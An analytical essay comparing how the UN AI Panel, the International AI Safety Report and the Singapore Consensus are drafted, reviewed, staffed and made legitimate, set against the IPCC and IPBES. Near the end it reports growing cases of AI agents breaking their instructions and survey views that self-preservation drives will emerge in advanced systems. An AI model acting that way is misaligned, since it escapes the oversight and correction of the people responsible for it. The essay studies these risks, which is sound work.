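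In practice, it is hard to keep scientific findings separate from policy advice. The UN Panel writes that existing meetings between developers, states and scientists are too piecemeal and that "more sustained processes are needed", and it calls a UN-based platform a promising option. The Singapore Consensus calls for stronger incentives and accountability for developers. Both positions are moderate, but a government that disliked either one could reasonably ask which scientific finding supports it.

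**Drafting.** More than 30 people wrote the 2026 Safety Report, with Bengio as chair. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers, and Arvind Narayanan, his co-author on *AI as Normal Technology*, was a senior adviser, so the process included at least some critics of the AI safety community. The UN Panel's 40 members produced their report over one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Staff of the United Nations University and rapporteurs from several UN bodies helped draft it. In Singapore, a small team of lead writers updated the 2025 text with proposals from the Safety Report and other research agendas. A steering committee of 14 and the conference participants then commented over several rounds.

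Outside specialists reviewed early drafts of the Safety Report. A combined draft then went to the senior advisers, experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, civil society groups, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies could comment on a text about their own products, but the writers decided what to change.

The UN Panel's account of its process describes no outside review of the draft, and presents the report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts later. The Singapore participants, who included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, reviewed a document they had contributed to. This kind of review is a good way to find out what rival companies will accept, but it is less good at finding mistakes they all make.

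The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out how to handle disagreements among the country nominees about the first Safety Report. The chair and the secretariat would look for consensus, and if they failed, the chair would decide. A nominee who still objected could have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's representative used this option to say that the interim report's general tone was too negative. The government wrote these rules for the first report and meant to review them before any later one.

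The UN Panel has published nothing comparable. According to its disclaimer, the report represents "a broad consensus among its members", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings" ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous"). These statements show that some members disagree with some of the findings, but not how many members or which findings.

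This may be partly because governments gave the Panel few rules. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that states could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution. The resolution does not even specify how the Panel should adopt its rules of procedure.

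The Singapore Consensus aimed to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", so it was likely to leave out anything on which the participants remained divided.

None of the three texts needed governments' approval. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel states that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". Governments can comment on the Panel's work in the General Assembly up to twice a year, and the Panel has promised to take account of what the Global Dialogue produces, but neither gives a government control over what the Panel writes.

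This arrangement followed an argument between states. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited way to guide the Panel's administration and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries firmly opposed anything that might let governments influence the Panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggested a compromise in the form of an advisory council, which the resolution does not include. The council would have approved the annual report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. The same majority could have changed the wording, and members who disagreed could have added footnotes.

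### Where governments approve the summary

Governments play a much larger part in the two best-known environmental assessments. They help decide which questions the IPCC will study, they review its drafts, and representatives of 195 member states approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Scientists still judge the evidence and draft the reports. The full process usually takes five to seven years.

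The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) does similar work on nature. Its member states set the scope of each assessment and approve its summary, though typically in less detail than at the IPCC. IPBES forms and dissolves working groups as needed and accepts a wider range of sources, including indigenous knowledge and credible reports that have not been peer reviewed. Pouget and colleagues note that this flexibility made its work somewhat less consistent and less relevant to policy.

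| Assessment | Who comments on the draft | How the text becomes final | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report 2026 | Outside specialists, country nominees, senior advisers, companies, civil society | The writing team decides, under the chair | About a year from the start of planning |
| UN Panel's Preliminary Report | The members; no outside review described | Broad agreement among the 40 members | About three months from the first meeting |
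| Singapore Consensus 2026 | The steering committee and conference participants | Broad consensus after several rounds of comments | Yearly; conference in May, text in July |
| IPCC | Experts and governments | Governments approve the summary line by line | Five to seven years |
| IPBES | Experts and governments | Governments approve the summary, usually in less detail | About three years |

The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation resembles the UN Panel more closely than the IPCC does, although people often compare the Panel with the IPCC. The committee studies how radiation affects people. Governments supply it with data and comment on its drafts, but they do not approve its reports. The General Assembly acknowledges the reports in resolutions afterwards. Pouget and colleagues doubted that this model would suit AI. They thought it worked for radiation partly because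 the science is fairly stable and the committee does not address the technology's economic benefits. AI is changing quickly, and the UN Panel has to assess its benefits too.

Unlike scientific review, approval by governments makes it awkward for them to dispute a sentence at the next negotiation, because their own delegations accepted it. Officials who spend days arguing over a summary also get to know the science and the people behind it. Pouget and colleagues regard this process as politically valuable in itself. But governments can also weaken a text they dislike, and critics have accused the IPCC of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. Approval has also become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

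Peter Haas advises that experts should reach consensus away from politicians, which favours the UN Panel's design over the IPCC's. But because delegates don't agree to the UN Panel's text before publication, its members have to earn legitimacy and relevance afterwards.

### What speed gains and what it costs

An assessment of frontier AI can go out of date in less than half the time an IPCC cycle takes. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A panel that began a five-year assessment in January 2025 would publish it in 2030, when much of its evidence would describe systems that few people still used. The UN Panel, by contrast, was able to cite documents from April and May in a report it released on 1 July.

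A yearly cycle also lets experts acknowledge what they missed. The 2025 Singapore Consensus divided safety research into assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. In 2026 the contributors added societal resilience, which means preparing institutions to withstand failures and misuse. They explained that the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention efforts were not enough. This comes close to what Ernst Haas called learning, because the contributors changed their view of what reduces harm and gave events as the reason. The example is modest, since they added one heading to a research agenda and kept the other three.

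The UN Panel gave up outside review in order to work quickly, and its text shows small signs of haste. A passage on evaluation refers readers to the wrong section, and the reference list includes the same paper on flattering chatbots twice in a row. More seriously, the Panel cites only one paper, from 2015, to support its claim that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems remain underdeveloped. The claim may well be right, but a paper that old cannot show that it is still true, and a reviewer would probably have asked for a newer source.

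Thematic briefs, such as the one the Panel issued in September 2026, are meant to be even faster, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. This may be acceptable for an urgent warning if readers know they are reading a brief.

The UN Panel had to fit its schedule to the diplomatic calendar. Its members first met in March 2026 and had to report in time for the Global Dialogue in July. The next annual report is for the Dialogue's session in May 2027, about ten months later. The Safety Report's team fitted specialist review and a second round of comments from countries, companies and civil society into roughly a year, so an annual report can have serious outside review. The Panel should have time for at least one round before May.

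### What a consensus can leave out

Even after careful review, a collective text can also leave out a risk because its scientists disagree about it. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, *Science*, 2007) identified this weakness just after the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out the possibility that the great ice sheets would flow into the ocean faster as the climate warmed, because the scientists could not agree on how to estimate it. The IPCC mentioned the omission, but a minister who saw only the headline range could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case, when it was only the top of the range the scientists could calculate.

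When experts write a shared assessment, they agree about the middle of the range but disagree about the extremes. No one can defend a particular number for the extreme case, so they leave it out, even if no one wants to suppress it. A reader may then assume that the risk is negligible. Oppenheimer and his co-authors argued that, with the basic science of warming well established, governments needed to hear about the extremes too.

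Many governments want an assessment of frontier AI because of the extreme cases, and the reports discuss them. The UN Panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The Safety Report describes several plausible paths to 2030, in which progress slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically because AI systems speed up AI research. This edition also draws on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute.

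Assessments of AI risk often don't state how likely their authors think a catastrophe is, or how many of them hold that view. IPCC authors use a fixed scale on which "likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%. The UN Panel's sentence uses "may", which has no defined probability, so a scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in three and another who puts it at one in ten thousand can both accept it. Tucker and colleagues recommend that the Panel adopt calibrated language, present competing views where its members disagree, and publish the threshold at which it declares a consensus.

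Recording dissent would address much of the problem that Oppenheimer and his co-authors described, and the UN Panel already has a mandate to document disagreements. The Panel names subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, but it rarely sets out its members' rival positions or the evidence that would decide between them. The rules for the first Safety Report were better on this point because they allowed footnotes and also required the writers to explain where and why experts disagreed.

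Pouget and colleagues mention only one dissent in the interim Safety Report, an objection that the report was too pessimistic. In the sea-level case, consensus had hidden a danger, but in AI it could hide views that the risks are either greater or smaller than the consensus suggests, including the view that the worst scenarios are far-fetched.

The composition of a group also affects how strong a statement it can agree on. The Singapore Consensus warns that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years". The UN Panel writes more cautiously that AI is lowering the expertise such an attack requires, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. People who attend a conference on AI safety probably share more assumptions about extreme risks than the UN Panel's 40 experts, who were chosen from every region and many disciplines. The stronger wording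 in the Singapore Consensus may therefore reflect a narrower group as well as a different reading of the evidence.

### One assessment or several

In August 2024, while the UN was still negotiating the creation of its panel, Pouget and colleagues argued that no single assessment could do everything governments wanted. A report that covers every country's concerns is slow to write and gives delegates more to argue about. Peer-reviewed research is more reliable, but the newest evidence on frontier AI often has not been peer-reviewed, and companies keep some of it secret. Involving governments makes them more willing to accept the findings but also gives them more chances to weaken those findings.

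One group of researchers proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with scientists and governments working on the text together as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and a permanent international organisation would host it. The group considered the network of government institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council as hosts and found none ideal. The institutes had the closest contact with frontier developers but represented few countries. The OECD was experienced but had a reputation as a club of rich nations, and the Science Council had wide membership but unreliable funding.

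Since then, governments have built about half of this. The work is divided by subject between a broad UN report and a narrower Safety Report. But both are annual reports written by independent experts, and governments approve neither. The slow report that governments would write jointly with scientists does not exist. The Safety Report also still lacks a permanent international home. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat.

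The UN will instead keep political negotiation separate from the science. The UN General Assembly has asked the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. This protects the Panel's text from bargaining, but it also lets delegates negotiate a statement about AI without having committed to the Panel's findings.

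Having several assessments has advantages. If a dispute stalls one, governments can still read the others. One specialised group can study loss of control in depth while another looks at schools and hospitals. An outside report can also influence the UN without any formal link. For example, UN bodies used the Stern Review of 2006, a study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government.

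The main disadvantage of having several reports is that governments can choose the one they like best. A ministry that wants to delay can quote the UN Panel on how poorly researchers understand biological risk, while one that wants new rules can quote the Singapore Consensus. Readers may also treat agreement among the reports as independent confirmation, but the reports are only partly independent. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN Panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Two other members of the UN Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The UN Panel cites the Safety Report to support its claim about developers' control of safety evidence, and the Singapore Consensus takes research proposals from it.

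Some overlap is useful, and Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing advisers and staff to help coordinate. But an error in the Safety Report could easily spread to the other two. The organisers could reduce this risk by giving each report some reviewers who worked on neither of the others, and by publishing a short comparison of where the reports differ and why. The comparison would also make it harder for a ministry to quote one report and ignore the others.

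Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led scientific report would be the most viable option if governments would support only one assessment. The UN can claim to speak to every country, which neither a conference in Singapore nor a secretariat run largely from London can do. Based on the evidence from 2026, though, the Safety Report has the stronger procedure for finding mistakes, and a single UN report would need to adopt it.

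## Who may legitimately advise international bodies

Governments may ignore even a careful report if they think the wrong people wrote it. David Cash and co-authors studied why officials use some scientific advice and disregard the rest, mostly in farming and environmental policy. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they argued that science is more likely to affect decisions when its users find it credible, salient and legitimate at the same time.

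The working paper *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) had already defined these terms. Information is credible to people if they think it meets scientific standards. It is salient if it bears on a choice they have to make and reaches them in time. It is legitimate if they think the process behind it was fair and considered the values and interests of those concerned.

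Because all three are judgements, a report can satisfy one audience but not another. Few ministers can check a claim about a frontier model themselves, so they judge its credibility by who took part, which organisations were involved, and whether the result seemed to be based on science or on somebody's interests.

Advice that does badly on one test can fail even if it does well on the others. Governments in the Convention on Biological Diversity largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because its scientists had answered questions the governments were not asking. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries began to question the process because it included too few of their scientists.

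### Why raising one can lower another

When a panel invites ministries to help choose its questions, its report becomes more useful to them, but outsiders may suspect that the ministries also chose the answers. If the panel excludes officials to protect its credibility, it may spend a year on a question nobody has to decide. Including more countries and professions makes the process fairer, but it can also widen the subject until the report is of little use to any particular reader.

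Scientists from a neglected region may know things that an advisory body's other members don't, ask questions that matter to their own governments, and make those governments readier to accept the body's conclusions.

Cash and colleagues describe a case in south-west Nebraska, where people were overpumping the underground reservoir that farmers depend on. Farmers and water managers told scientists which questions they needed answered, such as what would happen if farmers switched from corn to wheat. They left the modelling to government hydrogeologists and university researchers, whose peers reviewed the work. A local water manager and a farm adviser carried information between the groups.

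Cash and colleagues had no general formula for balancing the tests. Their Nebraska case suggests that a sensible starting point for frontier AI is to let governments influence the questions but not the findings.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and to recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to consider expertise, a mix of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. He also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. No more than two members could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve.

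Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.

The UN Panel's 40 members come from 33 countries, according to Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs it with Yoshua Bengio. She gave governments the figure at a June meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) counts twelve members as European, including one from Russia and one from Turkey. The United States and China have two members each.

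The limit of two members per nationality makes the Panel more legitimate to most of the world. It may make the Panel somewhat less credible among specialists, because the United States has far more than two leading AI researchers. But the Panel also has to assess how AI affects schools, farms and hospitals in countries that build no frontier models, which a group of engineers from California would know little about.

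Members of the Panel serve in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves and not for a government or employer. This gives them a reason to refuse instructions, but they may still depend on whoever pays them. UN employees could not serve, but government employees could, and Minkara lists government among the sectors members come from. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, alleging close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

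Governments wanted to insulate the Panel from the UN itself. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains that UN bodies with overlapping mandates on AI compete for shrinking donor funds, lobby governments and sometimes give self-serving advice about the rules. Governments therefore drew the secretariat from a group of UN agencies rather than giving it to the UN's digital office alone. They expected UN staff to handle administration and logistics and to stay out of the report's content.

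That separation has already weakened, because UN University staff and rapporteurs from UN bodies helped draft the first report. Such help need not be improper. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, which applies much the same three tests, treats WHO staff as helping scientists reach consensus and decision makers consider the result. But people who help draft a report can influence it, so the Panel should state which passages UN staff worked on.

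The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and encouraged states, foundations and companies to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), the first report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, a foundation, as donors. By contrast, the UN's radiation committee draws on the regular UN budget, as Velasco and colleagues note. When Bengio briefed governments in June, he asked them to help pay for more in-person meetings. There is no sign that donors have influenced the findings, but the Panel is in a weaker position than the radiation committee because it must keep asking the governments it advises for money.

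At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on approving reports. The UN Panel has no such plenary, and its founding resolution left the question open. Britain's delegate urged the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

In June, Bengio described some of the members' procedures. The members formed seven working groups, each with a volunteer facilitator who had no extra say. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, made urgent editorial decisions, and any member could attend. Before publication, every member could read the whole text and have a disagreement stated at the end of the report. No member could veto the majority view, and none asked to record a disagreement.

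These rules seem reasonable, but the members devised some of them at a meeting in Madrid in April, less than three months before the deadline. An oral summary of the rules is also not enough, because a government that dislikes a future finding will want to check whether the Panel followed its procedure, and it can only do that with a published text.

### The vote of 117 to 2

The UN General Assembly created the Panel in August 2025 without a vote. When the list of members came before it in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Assembly has 193 members (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*), so 72 did not vote.

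The American delegate called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer reports that the United States also would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and that it was concerned about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the Panel's members.

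Most of this is an argument against a UN regulator, but the Panel has no power to regulate. The complaint about selection is stronger. The Secretary-General had to publish the criteria for the open call, but the resolution did not require him to explain why these 40 candidates succeeded and more than 2,500 others did not.

Supporters had different reasons for voting yes. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, wanted developing countries to have a fair part in shaping AI governance. China's own delegate asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The European Union, with Canada, South Korea and others, said the Panel's legitimacy depended on its members' independence. Spain and Costa Rica, which had led the negotiations on the resolution, argued that no state could build the necessary framework alone.

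American opposition matters more than the margin suggests, because the United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's top AI clusters, according to figures Fudan University takes from the Panel's report. The Panel may therefore have enough legitimacy with most governments but too little with the one with the most influence over frontier developers. Its two American members cannot make up for this, because they do not represent their government.

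### How close governments should be

Developing countries wanted what Oweke calls a "tenuous" link between governments and the Panel's administration, but richer countries opposed even that. Each side had a good argument. Ressa told the General Assembly that developing countries understand better than anyone what it means to depend on systems they did not build, cannot inspect and do not control. They had reason to fear that an independent panel would reflect the priorities of the countries where most AI researchers work. But governments that control the Panel's administration can also come to control its content. A government that disliked one working group could delay its meetings or question its budget without editing the report.

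Richer countries mostly prevailed, though governments kept some indirect influence. They can nominate candidates, question the co-chairs and withhold money. They can also reconsider the Panel's terms of reference at the General Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029.

The disagreement returned in another form at the June meeting. The Group of 77 asked what "concrete recommendation" the Panel was considering on access to technology, and how it would approach finance and technology transfer. India, which belongs to the group, warned the Panel not to become a forum for political negotiation or policy prescription. Bengio agreed with India, saying that the Panel makes no recommendations because it would otherwise become politicised very quickly. In Cash's terms, he gave up some salience to protect credibility. A finance minister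 from a poor country may reasonably find the Panel's work less useful as a result.

Letting any government propose topics could recover some of that usefulness. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), delivered at the June meeting, suggested nine topics for short thematic briefs, including cybersecurity and AI's impact on children. Ressa then listed briefs that the members had discussed, and both lists included child safety and the environment. If the Panel published every proposal and explained which it had accepted, developing countries would get some of the influence they wanted, and no government would gain control over the findings.

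### Experts who work for AI companies

Governments disagreed about their own influence on the Panel, but they widely agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies. By Oweke's count, however, four of the 40 members work primarily for American technology firms. The two Americans on the Panel are a professor at the University of Minnesota and a retired professor from the University of Colorado, so all four company employees must count towards other countries' limits. The limits apply to each nationality and each affiliation, but not to the industry as a whole.

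Oweke's figure is also a narrow measure of industry ties, because it leaves out past jobs and companies elsewhere. Jian Wang, one of the two Chinese members, founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory.

The case for including company experts is that they know the systems. They have seen how staff run safety tests and what usually goes wrong, and they know which published scores deserve little trust, while an academic may never have used a frontier model with its safeguards switched off. Velasco and colleagues want scientific panels to draw on private-sector knowledge, provided the panels preserve integrity and avoid conflicts of interest. Employees can also be honest when it goes against their employer's interests, as the industry scientists in Peter Haas's ozone example were.

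But company experts may be unable to share the knowledge that makes them valuable. An employee who knows about an unpublished failure probably has a duty to keep it confidential, and the Panel is only allowed to analyse existing research. Company experts can help colleagues interpret public evidence, but they cannot easily add to it.

The case against rests partly on industry funding, which Oweke argues skews AI research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. He also notes that some firms employing Panel members have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research. He links to the case of Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 after a dispute over the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. She says Google fired her, while the company said she had resigned.

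Four members cannot outvote 36, but the Panel does most of its work by consensus in groups that average about six people, where one persistent member could soften a sentence about developers' safety tests. Readers who judge credibility by who took part may suspect this even if it never happens.

The Panel already uses one of three available remedies. Candidates had to disclose their financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. Ressa added that the Panel has confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can enter its meetings or see its documents. These limits partly answer the European Union's concern that members' employers might gain access to the deliberations. But the resolution does not require the Panel to publish the disclosures, so outside readers may not be able to weigh a member's interests.

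Recusal would go further, since a member with a conflict would take no part in the relevant passages. The resolution does not mention it, and the Panel's working methods make it difficult. Members chose their own working groups and agreed unanimously that everyone could attend the other groups' meetings and read their drafts. This helps prevent mistakes, but it would also let a recused member follow and perhaps influence the discussion. The Panel could still bar company employees from drafting or deciding on passages about their employers' models, the concentration of market power and the quality of developers' tests. They could work normally on crop forecasting or medical uses, unless their employer sold the product in question.

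The safest way to learn what companies know about frontier risks is to hear their staff as **witnesses who do not write the report**. The staff would explain their evidence and answer questions, then leave before the experts decided on their conclusions. The Safety Report comes close to this by letting companies comment but not write.

International bodies already hear directly from company leaders. The Associated Press reported that Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. Council members knew whom they worked for, which makes such testimony easier to discount than an unsigned sentence in a scientific report. It is still much better if independent experts can check what the witnesses say. The UN Panel can do this only in part for the Security Council, because the Council deals with peace and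 security and the Panel may not assess military uses of AI.

### Other possible advisers

The European Union limits company influence more strictly. Under Article 68 of its AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to support enforcement. Each expert must have current expertise and be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so an employee of Google or OpenAI could not serve. The Commission must also ensure fair gender and geographic representation. The experts may not take instructions from anyone and must declare their interests publicly.

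This panel also has a formal power that the UN's experts lack. Under Article 90 of the Act, it can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the Union. It can also send one if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for the Act's strictest duties, which depend partly on a compute threshold. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons for concern. The Commission may then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model, but does not have to.

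The panel can also ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work, which may give it access to evidence that developers have not published. It serves only one regulator, which weakens it as a global adviser. A government in Africa or Latin America had no part in writing the Act or choosing the experts, and may have little reason to treat the panel's alerts as advice to itself.

Government test institutes don't sell models, and they have direct experience that most academics lack. This makes them credible, and their ability to test new models quickly makes their findings salient. But their staff work for governments that want to attract AI companies and stay ahead of rivals, and few countries belong to their international network. The institutes are therefore better suited to supplying evidence to a wider panel than to speaking for all countries.

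The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani argues that scientists' own institutions should take the leading role. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, bringing it together and forming a consensus about it. He thought the Safety Report was the best effort at bringing evidence together, but that nobody was forming a consensus. He proposed that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, take this on. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024.

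He suggested starting with cheap trials. NeurIPS could set up a year-round working group, invite papers that seek common ground, and hold debates, surveying researchers before and after. He rejected the AI summits as an alternative because politics dominates them. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris urged governments to address the full spectrum of AI risk, but in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, told the Paris summit he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

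Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding and that industry is well represented among its leaders and attendees. He thinks the conference can manage the resulting conflicts of interest much as it manages those in peer review. That seems optimistic, because a reviewer can avoid a colleague's paper fairly easily, but a large part of the field has an interest in whether governments regulate AI companies.

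He also defines legitimacy differently, calling a process legitimate if its participants are scientists and other scientists can easily join. That might satisfy AI researchers, but under Cash's test, people outside the profession must also think the process is fair. A nurse whose hospital buys an AI system has no say at NeurIPS, and neither does the government of Burkina Faso. Large surveys of researchers would still be useful to the UN Panel, because they could show whether its 40 members hold unusual views.

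Bommasani wrote before the UN Panel existed, and added in a note that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize the Panel's role. The Panel has survived American opposition so far. It does some of what Bommasani wanted, since its members must negotiate a text on which they broadly agree, but it has 40 members rather than thousands.

### One chair for two reports

Bengio's leadership of both the Safety Report and the UN Panel has practical benefits. He can keep the two from needlessly duplicating each other's work, and his experience running a large assessment probably helped a new panel with a tight deadline. The Panel's members also elected him, so the UN did not impose him on them.

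But it also makes the two reports less independent of each other. In June, delegates asked Bengio which risks were most urgent or least appreciated. He said that, in his own opinion, people underestimate how differently AI might develop in the coming years. The Safety Report also asks governments to consider several possible futures, and Bengio told delegates that the Panel's report would discuss them too. The reports may share this emphasis because the evidence supports it, but readers have no good way to tell whether it comes from the evidence or from Bengio's influence.

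The Panel's structure limits how Bengio can use his position, though some critics may see him as a representative of the AI safety community. The General Assembly required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and his co-chair, Ressa, has a different concern, the loss of a shared set of facts online. Any member can attend the editorial meetings and record an objection. Replacing Bengio with a scientist from NeurIPS would not necessarily create more distance, because Bommasani describes Bengio as a member of that conference's advisory board.

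The co-chairs also influence governments when they speak about the report. Ressa told delegates in June that it would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and ended by asking them for the courage to act. She may have described her colleagues accurately, but the report does not record members' individual views, so governments cannot use it to verify how worried the members are. Co-chairs would better protect the Panel's credibility if they said when they were going beyond what the members had agreed.

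Bengio's two roles were easier to justify in the Panel's first year than they will be later. Someone else should chair one of the reports once the Panel has settled its procedures. Until then, each report could state which of its leaders, writers and advisers also worked on the other.

### Authority and power compared

The people who know most about frontier models tend to have the weakest claim to impartiality, and the adviser with the most formal power is accountable to a single region.

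| Adviser | Source of authority | Independence safeguards | Formal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Panel | General Assembly resolution and vote | Members serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts; at most two per nationality or affiliation | Presents an annual report to the Global Dialogue; cannot bind anyone |
| Safety Report | Request from governments at Bletchley Park; its writers' expertise | Governments and companies comment, but the writers decide | None |
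| EU scientific panel | The EU's AI Act | No ties to AI providers; no outside instructions; public declarations of interests | Can issue qualified alerts, on which the Commission may act |
| Government test institutes | Their own governments | Separate from developers, but not from governments | Varies by country; access to models is often voluntary |
| NeurIPS (proposal) | Its standing among AI researchers | Would have to extend its conflict rules for reviewing papers | None |
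| Company leaders as witnesses | Knowledge of their own systems | None, though their interests are obvious | None |

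## How far experts agree about frontier AI risks

Most AI researchers who answer surveys think people in their field should worry about AI causing a catastrophe. They agree much less about how likely one is, how and when it might happen, and what to do about it.

| Claim | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|
| The hazard exists | Broad, though some prominent researchers reject the worst cases |
| Its mechanism is understood | Good for cyberattacks, partial for biological weapons, poor for loss of control |
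| Its probability is known | Almost none |
| Its timing is known | Poor, though survey dates have moved earlier |
| The right remedy is clear | Good on research priorities, poor on whether to slow development |

### Whether there is a danger

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) asked 111 people who had worked or taken graduate courses in machine learning about nine statements. Among them, 77% agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated", so at least a fifth agreed with both. These views are compatible, because a risk can deserve attention even if people exaggerate it. The 77% therefore agreed on little more than that the subject is worth taking seriously.

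Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and about one in ten replied. Those who replied may have been unusually worried about AI, or unusually annoyed by such worries. His comparisons between professions are even less reliable. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship with which Field was affiliated, and the sample probably included only seven safety researchers, because every average he gives for them is a multiple of one-seventh.

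### How the harm would happen

Experts understand cyberattacks best because they can already observe them. According to the 2026 Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues, criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real operations. The Singapore Consensus states that new models abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

The risk of biological misuse is harder to judge. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This uncertainty justified caution but did not show that a novice could succeed. Bengio and colleagues write in the Singapore Consensus that models now beat PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks. Written tests do not measure laboratory skill or access to materials and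 equipment, and the one randomised laboratory trial with novices used models from mid-2025, so it does not cover newer ones.

The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* warns only that AI "may allow" novices to misuse biotechnology and does not say how large the risk is. Leaving that out seems right, given how thin the evidence is.

The Panel is more definite about the factors that could lead to loss of control than about whether it would happen. It notes that reliable control methods are lacking, that nobody can scientifically guarantee an agent will follow its instructions, and that cases of agents breaking them are accumulating. This evidence does not establish that such failures would become impossible for humans to reverse. The Safety Report's 2025 edition recorded that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it a risk of modest likelihood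 that deserved attention because of its severity.

Respondents to Field's survey seem to be divided because one cluster sees AI as a controllable tool, while the other expects uncontrollable agents. Of all respondents, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. The theory behind the worry is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. But 63% of respondents had never heard of it or knew only the name. Field thinks that unfamiliarity helps explain the lack of concern. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the theory.

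### How likely it is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. For its fourth survey, in December 2024, it questioned 1,580 people who had published at leading AI venues. It released the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a headline that summarises their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers were 21 months old when they were released, which is a long time in this field.

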